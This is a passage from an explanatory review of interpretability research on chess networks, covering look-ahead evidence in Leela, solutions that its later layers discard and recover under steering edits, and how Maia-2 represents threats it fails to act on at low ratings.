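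Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands, so the third move could influence the first. When they set the attention weight controlling this transfer to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions. These experiments don't show how often Leela does so in normal play, or whether it compares several lines.

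### The fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth turns. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect. The evidence that Leela looks seven moves ahead is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it looks three moves ahead.

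The effects also depended on which moves land on the same square. Cruz numbers the squares in order of appearance, so in the pattern 11223 the first two moves land on one square, the next two on another and the fifth on a third. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in these puzzles but hardly any in the pattern 11233, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. The same contrast appeared for the third move, which suggests Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances. It could also mean the mechanism recognises a few common patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by a blow elsewhere. Cruz says the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

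In another 609 puzzles, Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so Leela apparently represents both continuations. But the result doesn't show that the network compares the two outcomes. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so making one first move less likely tends to make the other more likely.

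### Solutions that later layers discard

In some puzzles, an earlier layer of Leela ranks the correct move first but the final layer does not, so Leela plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by applying the network's output layers to the activations after each earlier layer, much as Nanda and colleagues had done to see when Othello-GPT computes the legal moves. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

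Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases, even with so many layers that could rank the right move first, because 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last feed-forward layer. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects on the forgotten ones. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

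Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe play. To measure such a preference, they took a Stockfish term c, such as the threats that the opponent poses, and calculated its expected change under the network's move probabilities:

Δc = Σ p(m)·[c(after m) − c(before m)], summed over legal moves m.

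They then averaged the gradient of Δc with respect to the activations over positions from ordinary play. This gave a vector g, and they edited the activations by

h' = h + α·L·g/‖g‖,

where L is the average length of the activation vector at that layer. The best edit used the "opponent threats" vector at layer 13 with α = −0.5, so that the network put less weight on reducing those threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the network had failed and lost 129 that it had solved. With strengths chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the average result for random vectors.

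The edit clearly changes the balance between caution and attack, but it may do more than uncover forgotten solutions. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. A network that became bolder would do better on puzzles anyway, because the winning moves are often sacrifices. The late layers also make the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between the outputs of different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the layer before it.

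When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training to match a cautious search doesn't explain the failures either. The network probably learned a preference that suits most positions and also applies it in the rare positions where it is wrong. Researchers don't yet know how the last layers implement that preference.

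A newer Leela network's output in one position fits this account. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where White can mate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They removed individual features, recorded the effects, and traced the mating move's lower probability to too much weight on defence around White's pawn on g2.

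### Maia-2 at different ratings

Maia-2 predicts the move that a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, gave it the position and the ratings of both players, sorted into 11 groups. Convolutional layers first turn the position into eight tokens, without using the ratings. Two transformer blocks then process the tokens, and the ratings change how their attention heads work:

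Q' = Q + e·W.

Q is the query vector, which determines where an attention head draws information from; e represents the two ratings; and W is a learned matrix. A final linear layer, the same for every rating, turns the result into a score for each move.

Researchers can therefore change the rating without changing the position or the weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network plays worse at low ratings because it represents less about the position or because it represents the same facts but doesn't act on them. They collected 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and keeps choosing it at every rating above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

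They trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 ask whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest cover features such as forks, pins and open files. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly varied with the rating, and the standard deviation across ratings was 0.57 percentage points for a typical concept. Probes fitted at the highest rating were about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the network stores the concepts in nearly the same format at both.

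Part of this stability follows from the network's design. The eight tokens are identical at every rating when they enter the first block, and each block adds to them, so any concept that the convolutional layers have already made readable will stay readable unless a block obscures it. Probing the tokens before the first block would show how much of the 96% was already present. The concepts also describe only the current board. In earlier probes, Tang and colleagues found that the network's representation of more skill-dependent concepts, such as an overall evaluation of the position, did vary with the rating.

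### Recovering the best move

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the stronger moves at low ratings in two ways, for the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In the first, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the second block's feed-forward output. For each concept, they picked the features that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it, and multiplied their strengths by a factor α between 2 and 20. For a feature with strength f and direction d, this adds

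(α − 1)·f·d.

The edit therefore does nothing if the feature is inactive. The researchers tuned the factor and the number of features on separate positions, and repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features as a control.

In the second, they left all the activations alone and retrained only the output layer, which has 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move. Each concept got its own output layer. The share of best moves, in per cent, was:

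| Rating | Unedited | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The random features show that not every disturbance of this kind helps. Amplifying the concept features changed the accuracy of the concept probes by only 0.86 percentage points on average, so the better moves don't come from the concepts becoming much easier to read. The network already represents the threat at a low rating, and strengthening that signal makes it more likely to respond to the threat.

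The retrained output layer is a linear probe with the best move as its label. It scored 82.8%, so a weighted sum of the low-rating activations is often enough to pick out that move. Most of that score doesn't depend on low-rating training examples, because a layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still scored 80.0% in the lowest band. Like any probe score, the 82.8% measures what can be read from the activations and doesn't establish how the network uses them.

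Both methods also have an advantage over the unedited network, because a position counted for a concept only if the concept was present and the best move acted on it, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece. An output layer trained on positions with such a piece on e5 could get many of them right by favouring captures on e5. When the researchers tested each layer on positions selected for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. They conclude that each layer has learned to use one concept, but a layer that only favoured certain moves would show the same pattern. A useful control would be to raise the scores of all moves that act on the concept, regardless of the activations, and count how many best moves this recovers.

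Even with this reservation, a blunder by Maia-2 at a low rating is poor evidence that it failed to detect the threat. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model under one condition can understate what it could do with the knowledge it has. They add that their results don't show that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer is a deliberate attempt to hide an ability.

The difference in play between ratings must arise in the two transformer blocks, because the output layer is the same at every rating and doesn't receive the rating directly. Retraining that layer therefore doesn't reveal how a lower rating normally weakens the network's play. The lower rating might weaken the signals for a threat, strengthen the signals for moves that beginners like, or both. A probe that only detects whether a threat is present could miss these changes. Researchers could look for the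 source by running the same position at two ratings and patching one attention head at a time from the high-rating run into the low-rating one.

Researchers could also average the difference in activations between the high-rating and low-rating runs over many positions, then add it at the low rating. This vector would resemble the skill vector in Karvonen's models, but it would come from exactly matched positions. If adding it recovered most of the best moves, the rating would act largely as a general shift in the activations. If it recovered few, the effect of the rating would have to depend on the position.
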